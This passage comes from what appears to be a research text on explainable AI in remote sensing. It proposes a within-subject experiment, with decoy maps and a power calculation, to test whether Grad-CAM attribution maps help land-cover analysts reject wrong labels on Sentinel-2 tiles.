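Attribution maps may have an advantage with satellite images that they lack with photographs, because a network trained on ten Sentinel-2 bands uses information that an ordinary colour display leaves out. With a photograph, people see the same three colours as the network. If a map highlights a field that looks unremarkable on the screen, an analyst might check the field's near-infrared values. None of the studies above tested this.

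Maps should also be more useful when the evidence for a label is small and easy to overlook. Müller cites older research on visual inspection, in which correct highlights consistently improved people's performance and misplaced ones harmed it. If a network adds "Urban fabric" to the labels of a pasture tile, a heatmap with 300 m cells is detailed enough to show the analyst which corner supposedly contains houses, so the analyst can check whether any are there.

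Maps will therefore probably be little help to analysts in catching confusions between similar classes that fill most of a tile. In photographs, maps have done worst on such confusions, and neither expertise nor the overhead view adds information to the map about what distinguishes the two classes. Maps are more likely to help with small features and with shortcuts outside the class.

### An experiment with land-cover analysts

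A direct test would not have to be large. The network should be an ordinary ResNet, and its Grad-CAM maps should first pass a randomisation test and a removal test on mixed tiles. Otherwise, a failure to help people might only mean that the maps were unfaithful. The analysts would come from mapping or environmental agencies and practise on labelled examples before they start. They would then accept or reject labels in three conditions:

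- the tile, the label and the network's confidence
- the same with Grad-CAM maps for the predicted class and the second most likely class
- the same with two decoy maps made from the strength of edges and textures in the tile, drawn on the same 16 cells and in the same colours

The decoy maps control for the effect of having any map to look at. If they help people as much as the real maps do, the benefit comes from examining the tile more closely and not from information about the network.

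The researchers would need a pool of about 540 tiles, including 180 that the network mislabelled. Half of these errors should be confusions between similar classes, and half should come from a known shortcut, which the researchers could create by training the network on pastures that nearly always contain farm buildings. Because the CORINE polygons also contain errors, someone has to check every tile's label against aerial photographs or a field survey.

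Each analyst would judge 180 tiles, 60 in each of the three conditions. In each condition, 20 tiles would have a wrong label and 40 a correct one. At 30 seconds per tile, this would take an hour and a half. No analyst would see the same tile twice, and across analysts every tile would appear equally often in each condition, so easy tiles couldn't favour one condition as they may have done in the study of building damage.

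The main outcome would be balanced accuracy, the average of the share of wrong labels rejected and the share of correct labels accepted. In the invented example at the start of this section, balanced accuracy falls from 67.5% to 59.5% when people see the map, even though overall accuracy rises. The researchers should also publish the two shares separately. They should record the time per tile as well, because a slow method may catch fewer errors per hour.

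The number of analysts follows from the smallest effect worth finding. Suppose this is 5 percentage points of balanced accuracy, which is the same as catching 10 more of every 100 wrong labels without rejecting more correct ones. For a conventional test with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the formula is:

number of analysts = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / effect)²

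The standard deviation measures how much the difference between the two conditions varies from analyst to analyst. If analysts catch half of the errors and accept 90% of the correct labels, chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 8.6 points with this number of tiles. Real differences in how much analysts benefit could raise it to 10. With a standard deviation of 10, the formula gives 7.84 × 4 = 31.4 analysts, so 36 would be enough even if a few dropped out. If a pilot study found a standard deviation of 15 points, the formula would give 71.

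Giving each condition its own group would require far more analysts. With a standard deviation of 10 points in each group, detecting the same effect would take 63 analysts per group, or 189 in total. Nguyen and colleagues had about half as many per group.

With 36 analysts each seeing only 10 errors of each type per condition, a comparison limited to shortcut errors could reliably detect only an improvement of more than about 10 percentage points in the share caught. A third of the labels would also be wrong, more than most analysts meet in their work, and people may look less carefully when errors are rare. A second round with 10% wrong labels would test whether they do, but it would need many more tiles to include the same number of errors.

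The results could also differ by type of error. If the real maps helped analysts catch shortcut errors but not confusions between similar classes, an agency would have good reason to use maps when testing a new network and to leave them out of routine label checks.
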